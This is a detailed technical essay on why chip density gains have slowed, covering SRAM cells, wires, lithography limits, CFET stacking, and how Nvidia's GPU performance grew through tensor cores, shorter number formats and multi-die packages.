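The figure of 0.0175 µm² was probably worked out backwards from the density, since 38 Mb/mm² would imply a cell of roughly 0.018 µm² if overhead still took up 30% of the macro. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* seems to have made the opposite mistake when it estimated 18A's density at 31.8 Mb/mm² from its cell size. Patel and Ahmad derived the same density for a 0.021 µm² cell with 30% overhead. Zuhair's *Intel 18A process reportedly comes with SRAM density on par with TSMC* later reported that N2 and 18A had the same density.

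Trimming the overhead can raise density by at most 25% over N2's, because a macro with no overhead would reach 1 ÷ 0.021 = 47.6 Mb/mm². Any gain beyond that needs a smaller cell.

TSMC says its A14 process will have a smaller SRAM cell, at under 0.017 µm². 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) describes this as the end of an eight-year stall and puts the reduction in cell area at more than 19%. If cells fill 80% of a macro, as on N2, A14's SRAM density would be about 47 Mb/mm².

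The smaller cell also explains why A14's mixed-chip gain of 1.2× is so close to its logic gain of 1.23×. If SRAM macros gain as much as the cell does and analog circuits shrink 1.1-fold, the sum is:

0.5 × 1.23 + 0.3 × 1.24 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.21

With no improvement in SRAM, the result would be 1.14. About a third of A14's gain in chip density therefore depends on a smaller SRAM cell that TSMC has not yet put into volume production. Even if TSMC does so, its SRAM cell will have shrunk only once in eight years.

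### Intel and Samsung

Intel's SRAM cell used to be larger than TSMC's but now matches it, having shrunk from 0.024 µm² on Intel 4 to 0.021 µm² on 18A. Intel's logic density has grown at about the same pace as TSMC's. Its 10nm process, in volume production from 2019, had 100.8 MTr/mm², and the dense cells of 18A, from 2025, have 184 MTr/mm² by Bohr's formula. Density rose by a factor of 1.83 in six years, which is a doubling every 6.9 years.

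Measuring from one process to the next can make Intel look faster, because it delivered its 10nm process years late and then released several more in quick succession. Density rose about 1.3× from Intel 3 to 18A in little more than a year.

Samsung's gains have been less regular. Jones estimated that the first version of its 3nm process was 1.19 times as dense as its 5nm process, and the second version 1.35 times as dense. Its 2nm process added no logic density over SF3P. Over the whole period, Samsung's density has grown nearly as fast as TSMC's, but it remains lower. Jones estimated that TSMC's densest 5nm logic was 1.30 times as dense as Samsung's. At 2nm the ratio is about 1.36, based on the TechInsights densities in All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. The two ratios come from separate analyses, so the small difference between them may not mean much.

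권 reports that Samsung plans to release a third generation of its 2nm process in 2027 or 2028 and doesn't plan to release its 1.4nm process until 2029, a year after TSMC's.

### Is Moore's law dead?

People in the industry give opposite answers to this question, mostly because they measure different things.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in September 2022 that Moore's law was dead, meaning that buyers could no longer expect twice the performance at the same cost every year and a half. His version adds a condition on price to the popular version of the law. Even if transistor density doubled on schedule, his version would fail if the price of a wafer doubled too.

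Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said within days that Moore's law was alive and well. He counted transistors per package, and expected the number to rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030. That would be a doubling every 2.4 years, but a company can achieve it by putting more silicon into each package, even if density barely increases. Late in 2023, Gelsinger accepted that the pace had slowed to a doubling roughly every three years.

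Patel and Ahmad called Moore's law "dead in economic terms" in December 2022, based on the cost per transistor, which is the measure closest to Moore's original one. They calculated that N3E wafers cost about 35% more than N5 wafers. The densest logic would still become somewhat cheaper per transistor, but a typical mixed chip, which gains 30% in density, would not.

Kevin Zhang, who is responsible for TSMC's technology roadmap, has said he doesn't care whether Moore's law is alive or dead as long as the technology keeps improving. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, Anton Shilov asked him about diminishing returns, listing gains of around 30% from N5 to N3, 15% from N3 to N2 and 7 to 10% for A16. Zhang answered that density was rising by about 20% per generation and that TSMC had enough innovations coming to continue the trend beyond A14.

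Zhang didn't dispute Shilov's numbers, but he counted different processes as generations, going from 5nm to 3nm, 2nm and A14 and leaving out A16. The gains in that sequence are 30%, 15% and 20%, which average 21.5%, so his figure is accurate. His sequence is also fairer for judging density, since A16 keeps N2P's transistors. But a steady 20% is low by historical standards. Zhang called A14 a "very, very substantial technology" in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025), and its logic gain was 23%. Gwennap, writing about 3nm a few years earlier, treated a 2× gain as usual.

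SemiAnalysis is gloomier. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl". That fairly describes density, which is growing at 7 or 8% a year when doubling every two years requires 41%. They add that Moore's law sometimes feels like "Moore's Wall", but they also note that the industry has a long record of proving pessimists wrong, and they see promising inventions for the next decade and beyond.

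Moore's law, taken as a doubling of density every two years, has not held since 2020. TSMC's own figures are enough to show this, and there is little disagreement about it. How long gains of about 20% per generation can last is still an open question. Zhang expects them to continue after A14, while Wong and colleagues warn that little room is left for further scaling.

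## Why does each shrink bring less than the last?

A shrink used to make every part of a circuit smaller by about the same factor. Now several parts have almost stopped shrinking, and they take up a growing share of the area. For example, gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, fell from 57 nm on TSMC's N7 process to 51 nm on N5 and then to 45 nm on N3, as James noted in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. At the old rate of 30% per generation, it would have reached 28 nm on N3. The tightest stacked transistors that Samsung showed in 2026, a design for the 2030s, still have a gate pitch of 42 nm.

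Some of the causes are physical limits that no amount of spending would remove. Others are engineering or cost limits, and the industry has found ways around many of these.

### Gates, contacts and spacers

A transistor's channel connects two terminals, the source and the drain, and the voltage on the gate determines whether current flows between them. If the channel is very short, the drain's electric field reaches far enough into it to lower the barrier that blocks the current, so the transistor leaks when it should be off. A thinner channel leaks less, because every part of it is close to the gate.

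Engineers measure the gate's control by the subthreshold swing, the change in gate voltage that cuts the leakage tenfold. Because of the thermal energy of electrons, the swing of a conventional transistor can't fall below about 60 millivolts at room temperature. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) gives typical values of 80 to 100 millivolts for flat transistors, 65 to 85 for FinFETs and 60 to 75 for nanosheets. The newest transistors are already near the limit.

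Intel has made silicon transistors with gates 6 nm long. According to Lammers, their channels could be as thin as 3 nm before collisions with the surface slowed the electrons, but Semiconductor Digest reports that thinning them below 4 nm gave very little extra protection against the drain's field. Tunnelling is a firmer limit. As gates shrink below about 10 nm, more electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it, and Wong and colleagues call the resulting leakage "a physics wall". Other channel materials would shift this limit, but silicon can't avoid it.

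Even a much shorter gate would save little area. Suppose the gates on Intel's 18A process were 13 nm long, roughly the practical minimum for a nanosheet. The gate pitch is 50 nm, so the contact and the two insulating spacers would take up the other 37 nm. Cutting the gate to 6 nm would reduce the pitch to 43 nm and raise density by only 16%.

The contact is hard to shrink because resistance rises as the area where metal meets silicon gets smaller. Thinner spacers bring the gate closer to the contact, which adds capacitance and makes the transistor switch more slowly and use more energy. This is an engineering limit, since neither part has an exact minimum size and a maker could pack transistors more closely by accepting a slower, less efficient chip.

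### Wires

A wire's resistance is its resistivity times its length, divided by its cross-sectional area. If all dimensions shrink by 30%, the length falls to 0.7 of its old value and the area to 0.49, so resistance rises 1.4-fold.

Resistivity also rises in very thin wires. Electrons in copper normally travel about 40 nm between collisions, and in a wire narrower than that they hit the walls and the boundaries between crystal grains more often. Copper also needs a lining to stop its atoms from drifting into the insulator, and the lining conducts poorly. In a wire 16 nm wide with 3 nm of lining on each side, copper would fill only 10 nm of the width.

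Ruthenium's resistance rises less than copper's as wires narrow. Wong and colleagues report that Samsung aligned the crystal grains in ruthenium wires with a cross-section of 300 nm², which lowered their resistance by 46%. In Samsung's simulations, using aligned ruthenium in the first full wiring layer reduced the product of resistance and capacitance, which determines signal delay, by 26%. Imec, a Belgian institute that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers, built two layers of ruthenium wiring at a pitch of 16 nm, half the tightest pitch on 18A, with a yield above 80%. Its roadmap has ruthenium replacing copper in the lowest wiring layer between the A14 and A10 nodes.

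TSMC wants to improve copper first, with a new lining and lower-resistance vertical connections. SemiWiki reports that for later steps TSMC is considering new metals separated by air gaps, which reduce capacitance, and graphene with other atoms inserted between its layers. Scattering is a physical effect, but its size depends on the metal, so for now the wires are more a materials problem than a fixed physical limit.

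### Why SRAM cells resist shrinking

Two transistors with the same layout never behave identically. Their edges are slightly rough, and the grains of metal in their gates lie differently, so their threshold voltages differ at random. The spread in these voltages is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the gate's area, so halving the area increases the spread by about 40%.

Most logic tolerates this variation, but an SRAM cell depends on a balance between its six transistors. They must hold the stored bit firmly enough that reading doesn't flip it, but loosely enough that writing can. The cell also uses some of the smallest transistors on the chip. A 50-megabyte cache has 400 million cells, so about one will lie nearly six standard deviations from the average. That cell must still work, or the chip must have a spare to replace it.

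Designers can raise the voltage, which uses more power, or add assist circuits that briefly shift voltages during a read or a write. Assist circuits take up area. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes a TSMC memory, built on the company's 2nm process, that uses write assist and works at voltages as low as 0.35 volts. More uniform manufacturing reduces the spread directly. The smaller cell that TSMC has announced for A14 suggests that the stall since N5 wasn't due to a physical limit.

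### The printing limit

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto the wafer. The smallest feature that it can print in one exposure is:

**smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, and ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the industry's EUV machines, gives its physical limit as 0.25. Current EUV machines have a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, while the newer High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55. With k1 at 0.3:

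- current EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 12.3 nm
- High-NA EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 = 7.4 nm

ASML rates the machines slightly more cautiously, at 13 and 8 nm. For a row of lines, the feature size is half the pitch, so these ratings correspond to minimum pitches of 26 and 16 nm. At k1 = 0.25, a High-NA machine would reach a pitch of 12.3 nm, the smallest physically possible with a single exposure.

Products use pitches well above these. The tightest pitch on 18A is 32 nm, a k1 of 0.39. One reason is that each EUV photon carries so much energy that relatively few of them expose each feature, so random variation in their number can break a line or join two together.

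Chipmakers can use multiple patterning to print a finer pitch than one exposure allows. They can split a pattern between two or more masks, or print lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the lines, which leaves two strips of film for every line. Imec used the second method to make its 16 nm wires with an ordinary EUV machine. The limit on printing finer pitches is therefore mostly cost. Each extra exposure adds time, expense and a chance of misalignment, and James reports that TSMC went back to single patterning for some layers of N3E even though this gave up part of N3's density.

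High-NA machines can replace several exposures with one. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5000* advertises features 1.7 times smaller and transistor densities 2.9 times higher (1.7 squared). That gain would require gates, contacts and wires all to shrink by the same factor, but better optics don't lower a contact's resistance or stop a gate from leaking.

A High-NA machine costs about $380 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Its depth of focus is only 36% of the older machines', because depth of focus falls with the square of the NA. Its optics also shrink the pattern more in one direction than in the other, so with today's masks it exposes only half the usual area, according to imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*. Large AI dies would have to be stitched together from two exposures or laid out in smaller pieces.

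| Maker | Use of High-NA EUV | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Selected layers of some Panther Lake processors | 2026 |
| Samsung | DRAM | By 2028 |
| SK hynix | DRAM | 2028 |
| TSMC | Advanced logic | From 2030 |

Intel is using High-NA EUV more to test the machine than to shrink its chips. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) says that Intel can print the same layers on either type of EUV machine with matching yields, so High-NA does not make those chips denser.

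TSMC resisted High-NA EUV the longest. Its roadmap chief, Kevin Zhang, considered it too expensive for what it offered, according to SemiWiki. In September 2026 TSMC committed to using it from 2030 (ASML, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 or A11 as the likely first process, so TSMC plans to make A14 and A13 with today's machines. Samsung has set a date for using High-NA in memory but is more hesitant about logic. *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* (Chen, 2026) reports that the debate there is more about financial returns than yield.

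ASML and TSMC also want to lengthen the mask from six inches to twelve, which would restore the full exposure area. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. ASML expects the larger masks to raise the machines' productivity by up to 40%, according to *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026). Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* describes a further step, Hyper-NA, which would raise the NA above 0.75. At k1 = 0.3 and an NA of 0.75, the smallest feature would be 5.4 nm.

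### New structures in place of smaller dimensions

Much of the recent gain in density has come from rearranging the transistor and its wiring.

The FinFET replaced the flat transistor, whose gate covered only the top of the channel. With the gate on three sides of an upright fin, the channel leaked less, so gates could get shorter. The sides of the fin also carry current, so a taller fin can carry more current in the same area. As fins grew taller, designers needed fewer of them per transistor and could make cells shorter. Based on two gains that Jones reported, alternating between two fins and one on N3E made logic about 12% denser than keeping N5's fin counts. But a transistor can't have fewer than one fin, and very tall fins are fragile.

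A nanosheet transistor replaces the upright fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. More Than Moore describes sheets about 5 nm thick and 20 to 40 nm wide, three to a stack at TSMC and four at Intel. Designers can choose the width of the sheets freely, whereas they can widen a fin transistor only by adding whole fins. The direct gain in density is small, since reducing the minimum gate length from 16 to 13 nm saves about 6% of a 50 nm pitch, and the larger gain is in energy. TSMC says N2, its first process with nanosheets, is 15% faster than its 3nm process at the same power or uses 30% less power at the same speed, though other changes contributed.

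Moving the power wires to the back of the wafer leaves more room on the front for signals and allows shorter cells. TSMC's A16 nearly isolates the effect because it is N2P with backside power. According to the VLSI Symposium, chip density is 8 to 10% higher than with N2P, and the chip is either 8 to 10% faster or uses 15 to 20% less power. Thick power wires on the back also cut the voltage lost on the way to the transistors to about a tenth, according to SemiWiki. Intel says backside power alone raises 18A's density and cell utilization (the share of the area that working cells fill) by 5 to 10%, and its speed by up to 4% at the same power. To get these gains, makers have to thin the wafer drastically and process both sides.

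Engineers also adjust the process and the cell layouts together, an approach called design-technology co-optimization. In *CMOS 2.0*, Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues (2025) credit it with much of the progress since the 20nm node. One of their examples is placing the gate's contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of beside it, which makes the cell shorter. Another is using one dummy gate between cells instead of two, which improved area at Intel by about 20%.

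These changes are hard to repeat. A designer can remove the second dummy gate only once, and after the power wires have moved to the back, there are none left to remove from the front. The next generation needs a different idea, and so far most ideas have brought gains of roughly 5 to 25% each.

### Stacking the two types of transistor

The complementary FET, or CFET, is the next large change on the roadmaps. Logic circuits pair n-type transistors, which conduct when the gate voltage is high, with p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. Today the two types sit side by side in a cell, with a gap between them. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, which removes the gap and lets both use the same area.

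Placing one transistor directly above another less than doubles the density, because the lower transistor still needs connections to power and signals, and these take up space. In More Than Moore's figures for IBM's research designs, gate pitch times cell height falls from 6,045 nm² in IBM's own 2nm process to 3,953 nm² with direct stacking, so density rises only 1.53-fold. IBM's new "nanostack" offsets the upper transistor sideways so that wires can reach both. This cuts the product to 2,958 nm², a 2.04-fold density gain over the 2nm process.

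IBM (2026) announced the nanostack as a 0.7nm technology with nearly twice the density of the 2nm research chip it unveiled in 2021. More Than Moore's figures suggest it would be 1.6 to 2.3 times as dense as TSMC's N2, with 382 to 548 million transistors per mm² compared with N2's 236 million for logic cells. If production began in 2031, six years after N2's, density would have doubled every five to nine years. The CFET could therefore continue the current pace or improve on it somewhat, but it wouldn't bring back a doubling every two years.

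Reaching the upper figure of 548 MTr/mm² requires very fine wiring, with four wires fitting in a cell 64 nm high. That means a wire pitch of 16 nm, which Wong and colleagues consider the practical limit of one High-NA exposure.

Demonstrations have progressed from single devices to small circuits. EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) lists TSMC's ring oscillator, a loop of 101 inverters that works only if every inverter works. VLSI Symposium describes the results from Samsung and Intel.

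| Developer | Date | Gate pitch | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | December 2024 | 48 nm | One inverter, with contacts from the back |
| TSMC | December 2025 | – | 101-stage ring oscillator and an SRAM cell |
| imec | December 2025 | – | Transistors with differently oriented silicon above and below |
| Samsung | June 2026 | 42 nm | Three nanosheets in each transistor |
| Intel | June 2026 | 45 nm | Inverters with backside power, working from 0.3 to 1 volt |
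| IBM | June 2026 | – | Inverter built from staggered transistors |

Yield is the largest unknown because a processor has billions of transistors. Electronic Specifier's *Imec demonstrates functional monolithic CFET devices* (2024) reports that only 11% of upper transistors survived when imec made the contacts to the lower ones from the front in its 2024 work. Imec showed that making those contacts from the back could raise the share to 79%.

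The heat used to form the second transistor can also damage the first. In IBM's tests, a conventional gate process raised the threshold voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased leakage through the gate about a hundredfold. A modified process avoided nearly all of this damage.

CFETs don't automatically bring more speed, either. Smaller cells leave room only for narrower sheets, which carry less current. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations in which an A7 CFET matched the speed of an N2-class nanosheet only after designers reduced the CFET's stray capacitance. The next two nodes, A5 and A3, needed further changes just to keep that speed. These results also matter for cost because, according to imec, chipmakers are reluctant to pay for a new transistor unless it will last several generations.

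Forecasts for CFET production have stayed in the 2030s. IBM expects production in about five years at the earliest. Imec places the CFET at its A7 node, which Wccftech expects around 2033. LaPedus (2024), in *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs*, gave 2031 or later and warned that CFETs might never reach production. Demonstrations since then make failure less likely, but none has shown that the process can be profitable.

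Opinions differ more on what could follow the CFET. Brunion and colleagues expect it to be the last silicon transistor design that scales, and see no proposal that could clearly continue the trend. IBM projects at least another decade of scaling, partly because its staggered layout could hold more than two layers of transistors. Each added layer would raise density without smaller features, but would also put more heat into the same area.

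## Where has the growth in GPU performance come from, and can it continue?

The transistor density of a typical chip grows by 7 or 8% a year, while the peak 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has grown by about 62% a year. Most of the difference came from building circuits for matrix arithmetic, using fewer bits for each number and putting more silicon into each package. Most of these steps work only once, so it matters how much each has contributed and how much more it can add.

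### Why two studies disagree about the trend

Del Sozzo and colleagues got the rate of 62% a year, a doubling every 1.43 years, by fitting an exponential curve to the specifications of 102 GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. For the best GPU of each year, the doubling time was 1.32 years. They used the peak rates in Nvidia's documents and treated a package with two dies as one GPU. For models from before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, they used the 32-bit rate.

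*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that performance at 16 bits grew by only 36% a year. The study, published by Epoch AI, covers more than 170 accelerators from many makers. Epoch AI includes a chip if someone used it to train a notable model, if cloud companies rent it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly designed it for machine learning. The dataset therefore includes gaming cards such as the GeForce RTX 4090 and chips that few laboratories ever bought, and each counts as much as an H100, which companies used to train many of the large models of 2023 and 2024.

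The larger difference is that Rahman's 16-bit trend keeps tensor cores separate, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include them. In Epoch AI's table, the P100 of April 2016 reached 21 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. The H100 of September 2022 reached about 130 trillion with its ordinary cores and 990 trillion with its tensor cores. Between these two chips, performance doubled every 2.5 years if only ordinary cores count, and every 1.2 years if tensor cores count too. The separation isn't complete, because the table's ordinary FP16 column lists 2,200 trillion FLOP/s for the B200, which is the tensor-core rate.

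AI models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, so the faster trend is closer to what a laboratory gets from a new chip. But that trend includes a one-time jump from the introduction of tensor cores in the V100 in 2017, which had six times the 16-bit performance of the P100, released about 15 months earlier. From the V100 to the Blackwell GPU of 2024, 16-bit performance rose twentyfold in seven years, doubling every 1.6 years. Blackwell has two dies and the V100 has one, so performance per die rose tenfold, doubling every 2.1 years.

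An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), covered 47 accelerators used for machine learning and 1,948 other GPUs. It found that FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years in both groups. Accelerators with 16-bit tensor cores ran, on average, eight times as fast in that mode as in ordinary FP32 on the same chip. Users got this gain, equal to three doublings or about seven years of progress at the FP32 rate, by changing the number format and the type of core.

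Huang's law, Nvidia's own account of the trend, shows even faster growth. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the version Nvidia presented in 2024 runs from the P100, at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, to the B200, at 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity, a mode that skips zeros. That is about a thousandfold increase in eight years, or 138% a year. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and sparsity for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about 130 means that performance in a fixed format doubled every 1.1 years. This is still faster than the long-run trend, partly because the period begins just before Nvidia introduced tensor cores and ends with a package that contains two dies.

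### Dally's breakdown

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has split the growth into its causes. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, compares the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the B200 at 20,000 trillion. He describes the gain as 5,000-fold in 12 years and attributes it to five factors:

| Source of the gain | What changed | Factor | Share on a log scale |
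|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | From 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | From single multiply-adds to whole matrix products | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | From 28nm to 4nm | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | Hardware skips half the values | 2 | 8% |
| Die size | Two of the largest possible dies | 2 | 8% |

The factors multiply to 4,800, close to the measured 5,076. On a logarithmic scale, the manufacturing process contributed 13% of the growth.

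Complex instructions help because a processor uses energy on every instruction before it does any arithmetic. In Dally's example, which uses the older 45nm process, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. A 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. A single tensor core instruction starts a block of multiplications that use 110 to 160 picojoules, which reduces the overhead to between 16 and 22% of the arithmetic. Little more can be gained this way, because removing the last 16% would cut Nvidia's energy per operation by at most 14%.

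Dally gave an earlier version of the breakdown in 2023, when the newest chip was the H100 and the gain was a thousandfold. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, lists the factors as 16 for number formats, 12.5 for instructions, 2.5 for the process and 2 for sparsity. Comparing the two versions shows what Dally credits for the fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200. Number formats contributed a factor of 2, the second die another 2, and the process 1.2, which multiply to 4.8. Complex instructions and sparsity added nothing. Almost the whole gain therefore came from halving the number of bits and doubling the number of dies.

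### What the extra transistors paid for

Dally's factor of 3 for the process is much smaller than the growth in transistors. From the K20X to the H100, the transistor count rose elevenfold, from 7.1 billion on 561 mm² of silicon to 80 billion on 814 mm². Density rose nearly eightfold, while Dally credits the process with a factor of 2.5. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, 29 times as many as the K20X, but his factors for process and die size multiply to only 6.

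The additional transistors went into wider arithmetic units. A tensor core has far more multipliers than an ordinary core, and Nvidia could fit hundreds of tensor cores on a chip only because each transistor took up much less area than before. Dally counts the resulting gain under instructions and number formats.

The identity for computing per chip divides the same growth differently, because it counts every transistor as a transistor:

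| | K20X (2012) | B200 (2024) | Ratio | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, finished die | 12.6 MTr/mm² | about 130 MTr/mm² | 10 | 27% |
| Silicon area | 561 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 2.9 | 12% |
| Clock rate | 0.73 GHz | 1.9 GHz | 2.6 | 11% |
| Operations per cycle, per million transistors | 0.76 | 51 | 67 | 49% |

Density contributed 27% of the growth by this count, twice the process's share in Dally's breakdown. The result also depends on the number format. At 16 bits without sparsity, a Blackwell GPU reaches 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, or 635 times the rate of the K20X, which had to run 16-bit work at its 32-bit speed. Density then accounts for 36% of the growth, and operations per transistor for 33%.

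Both ways of dividing the credit are valid, because the two kinds of progress depended on each other. Output would have risen about 76-fold if Nvidia had kept the K20X's design and only added transistors, area and clock speed, and 67-fold if it had used Blackwell's design with the K20X's 7.1 billion transistors and clock rate. Together, the changes raised output 5,000-fold. Slower density growth therefore matters more than the 13% in Dally's table suggests, since it also limits how much wider the arithmetic units can become. Shorter numbers are an exception to this limit, because they let designers fit more multipliers into the same number of transistors.

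### H100, Blackwell and Rubin at the same format

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, shows which of these sources of growth still work. Like Blackwell, it has two reticle-limited compute dies, so none of the improvement from Blackwell to Rubin came from adding compute dies. The rates below are for dense arithmetic (without sparsity), and one PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s.

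| Per GPU package | H100 (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Rubin ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion | 4.2 |
| 16-bit | 1 PFLOP/s | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 4 PFLOP/s | 4 |
| FP8 | 2 PFLOP/s | 5 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 8.8 |
| FP4 | – | 10 PFLOP/s | 35 PFLOP/s | – |
| FP64, ordinary cores | 0.034 PFLOP/s | 0.040 PFLOP/s | 0.033 PFLOP/s | 1.0 |

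The 16-bit row is easy to get wrong because Nvidia's figure for Blackwell assumes sparsity and its figure for Rubin doesn't. Nvidia lists 10 PFLOP/s for a Blackwell "superchip" with two GPUs, or 5 per GPU, and 4 per GPU for Rubin, so Rubin can look slower. Without sparsity, Blackwell reaches 2.5 PFLOP/s per GPU, which agrees with Epoch AI's table.

Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell and 1.6 times its 16-bit rate. Since the H100, the 16-bit rate has risen fourfold and the transistor count 4.2-fold, so designers have got no more 16-bit work per second out of each transistor in four years. The rate still doubled every two years, but one of the two doublings came from adding a second die.

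Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, attribute the 3.5-fold rise in FP4 output from Blackwell to Rubin to three changes. The number of streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of cores that repeat across a GPU, rose from 160 to 224. The tensor cores in each block doubled in width, to 32,768 FP4 multiply-adds per cycle per block. The clock rate rose by 25%, from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz. Together, these changes give 1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5. Nvidia widened the tensor cores only for FP4 and FP8, which is why the gain at 16 bits is much smaller. Chu and colleagues read this as a bet that most training and inference (running a finished model) will move to the shorter formats.

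Whether growth has slowed therefore depends on the number format. If 16-bit output had kept growing from Blackwell at the 68.7% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the best GPUs, it would have reached about 7 PFLOP/s in 2026, but Rubin delivers 4. At FP8, however, output has risen almost ninefold since the H100, doubling every 1.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out FP8 and FP4, reasoning that their rates follow from the 16-bit rate because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. That assumption was fair up to Blackwell, but on Rubin FP8 runs 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a 16-bit trend now understates the gain for anyone who can use fewer bits.

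A smaller problem is that the transistor counts may not cover the same parts. Blackwell's two dies include the circuits that connect the GPU to the outside, but Rubin has moved many of these to separate I/O dies. Nvidia lists 12 chips in a Rubin GPU. Eight are memory stacks, two are compute dies, and the other two match the I/O dies that Chu and colleagues describe, one for the link to the processor and one for the links to other GPUs. Nvidia gives 336 billion transistors as the count for the "full chip", which suggests but doesn't confirm that the I/O dies are included.

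According to TSMC's figures, moving from N5 to N3P should raise the density of a typical chip by about 1.35×. The gain from Blackwell to Rubin should be slightly smaller, because Blackwell's 4nm process is already slightly denser than N5. Yet Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell. Extra area on the I/O dies could explain part of the difference, if Nvidia includes their transistors in the total. A larger share of logic on the compute dies could also contribute, because recent processes have shrunk logic more than the analog circuits that Nvidia moved off those dies.

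### Why shorter numbers need less silicon

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a significand that holds its digits. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. Multiplying the significands takes the most circuitry because, as in long multiplication on paper, every digit of one must be multiplied by every digit of the other. A multiplier for n-bit significands therefore needs about n² small circuits.

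*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives multiplier areas that fit this rule closely. FP32 has a 24-bit significand and FP16 an 11-bit one, counting the leading 1 that the formats don't store. The rule predicts that an FP32 multiplier is (24 ÷ 11)² = 4.8 times as large as an FP16 one. In a 45nm process, the multipliers take up 7,700 and 1,640 µm², a ratio of 4.7.

The rule also helps to explain how Dally gets a factor of 32 from an eightfold reduction in bits. His factor for going from 32 bits to 8 is 16, the square of 4, but going from 8 bits to 4 brought a factor of only 2. Chips also have to add up the products, and they keep the running total in a longer format so that rounding errors don't accumulate, so the adder doesn't shrink along with the multiplier. In Dally's figures an FP32 adder takes 4,184 µm², more than twice the area of an FP16 multiplier. The wires and memory needed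 to move numbers around the chip also shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, not its square. Further savings on the multipliers therefore matter less once they are small compared with the adders, wires and memory.

### How 4-bit numbers keep their accuracy

Four bits can encode only 16 patterns. The FP4 format that Nvidia's chips use can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. The numbers inside an AI model cover a much wider range, so the chip stores them in small blocks and gives each block its own scale factor.

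Suppose a block contains the values 0.030, 0.019, 0.012 and 0.004. Dividing them by a scale of 0.005 gives 6, 3.8, 2.4 and 0.8. FP4 rounds these to 6, 4, 2 and 1, which represent 0.030, 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005. The errors are noticeable but tolerable. If one scale were used for a whole table of numbers whose largest value was 1.2, the scale would be 0.2, and the four values would become 0.15 or less and all round to zero.

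Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers with an 8-bit scale for each block. The scale adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. Dally describes a test chip that scaled vectors of 4-bit integers in a similar way. It ran the language model BERT with negligible loss of accuracy, and the scaling added only 0.8% to its energy use.

BERT on that chip was an inference task. Training is harder because a model learns through a very large number of small corrections, and it can't learn from those the chip always rounds to zero. Engineers deal with this partly through stochastic rounding, which rounds 0.1 to 1 a tenth of the time and to 0 otherwise, so the average is correct. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a language model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), doing most of the matrix arithmetic in NVFP4. It was nearly as accurate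 as the same model trained in FP8, though the researchers kept some sensitive layers at higher precision.

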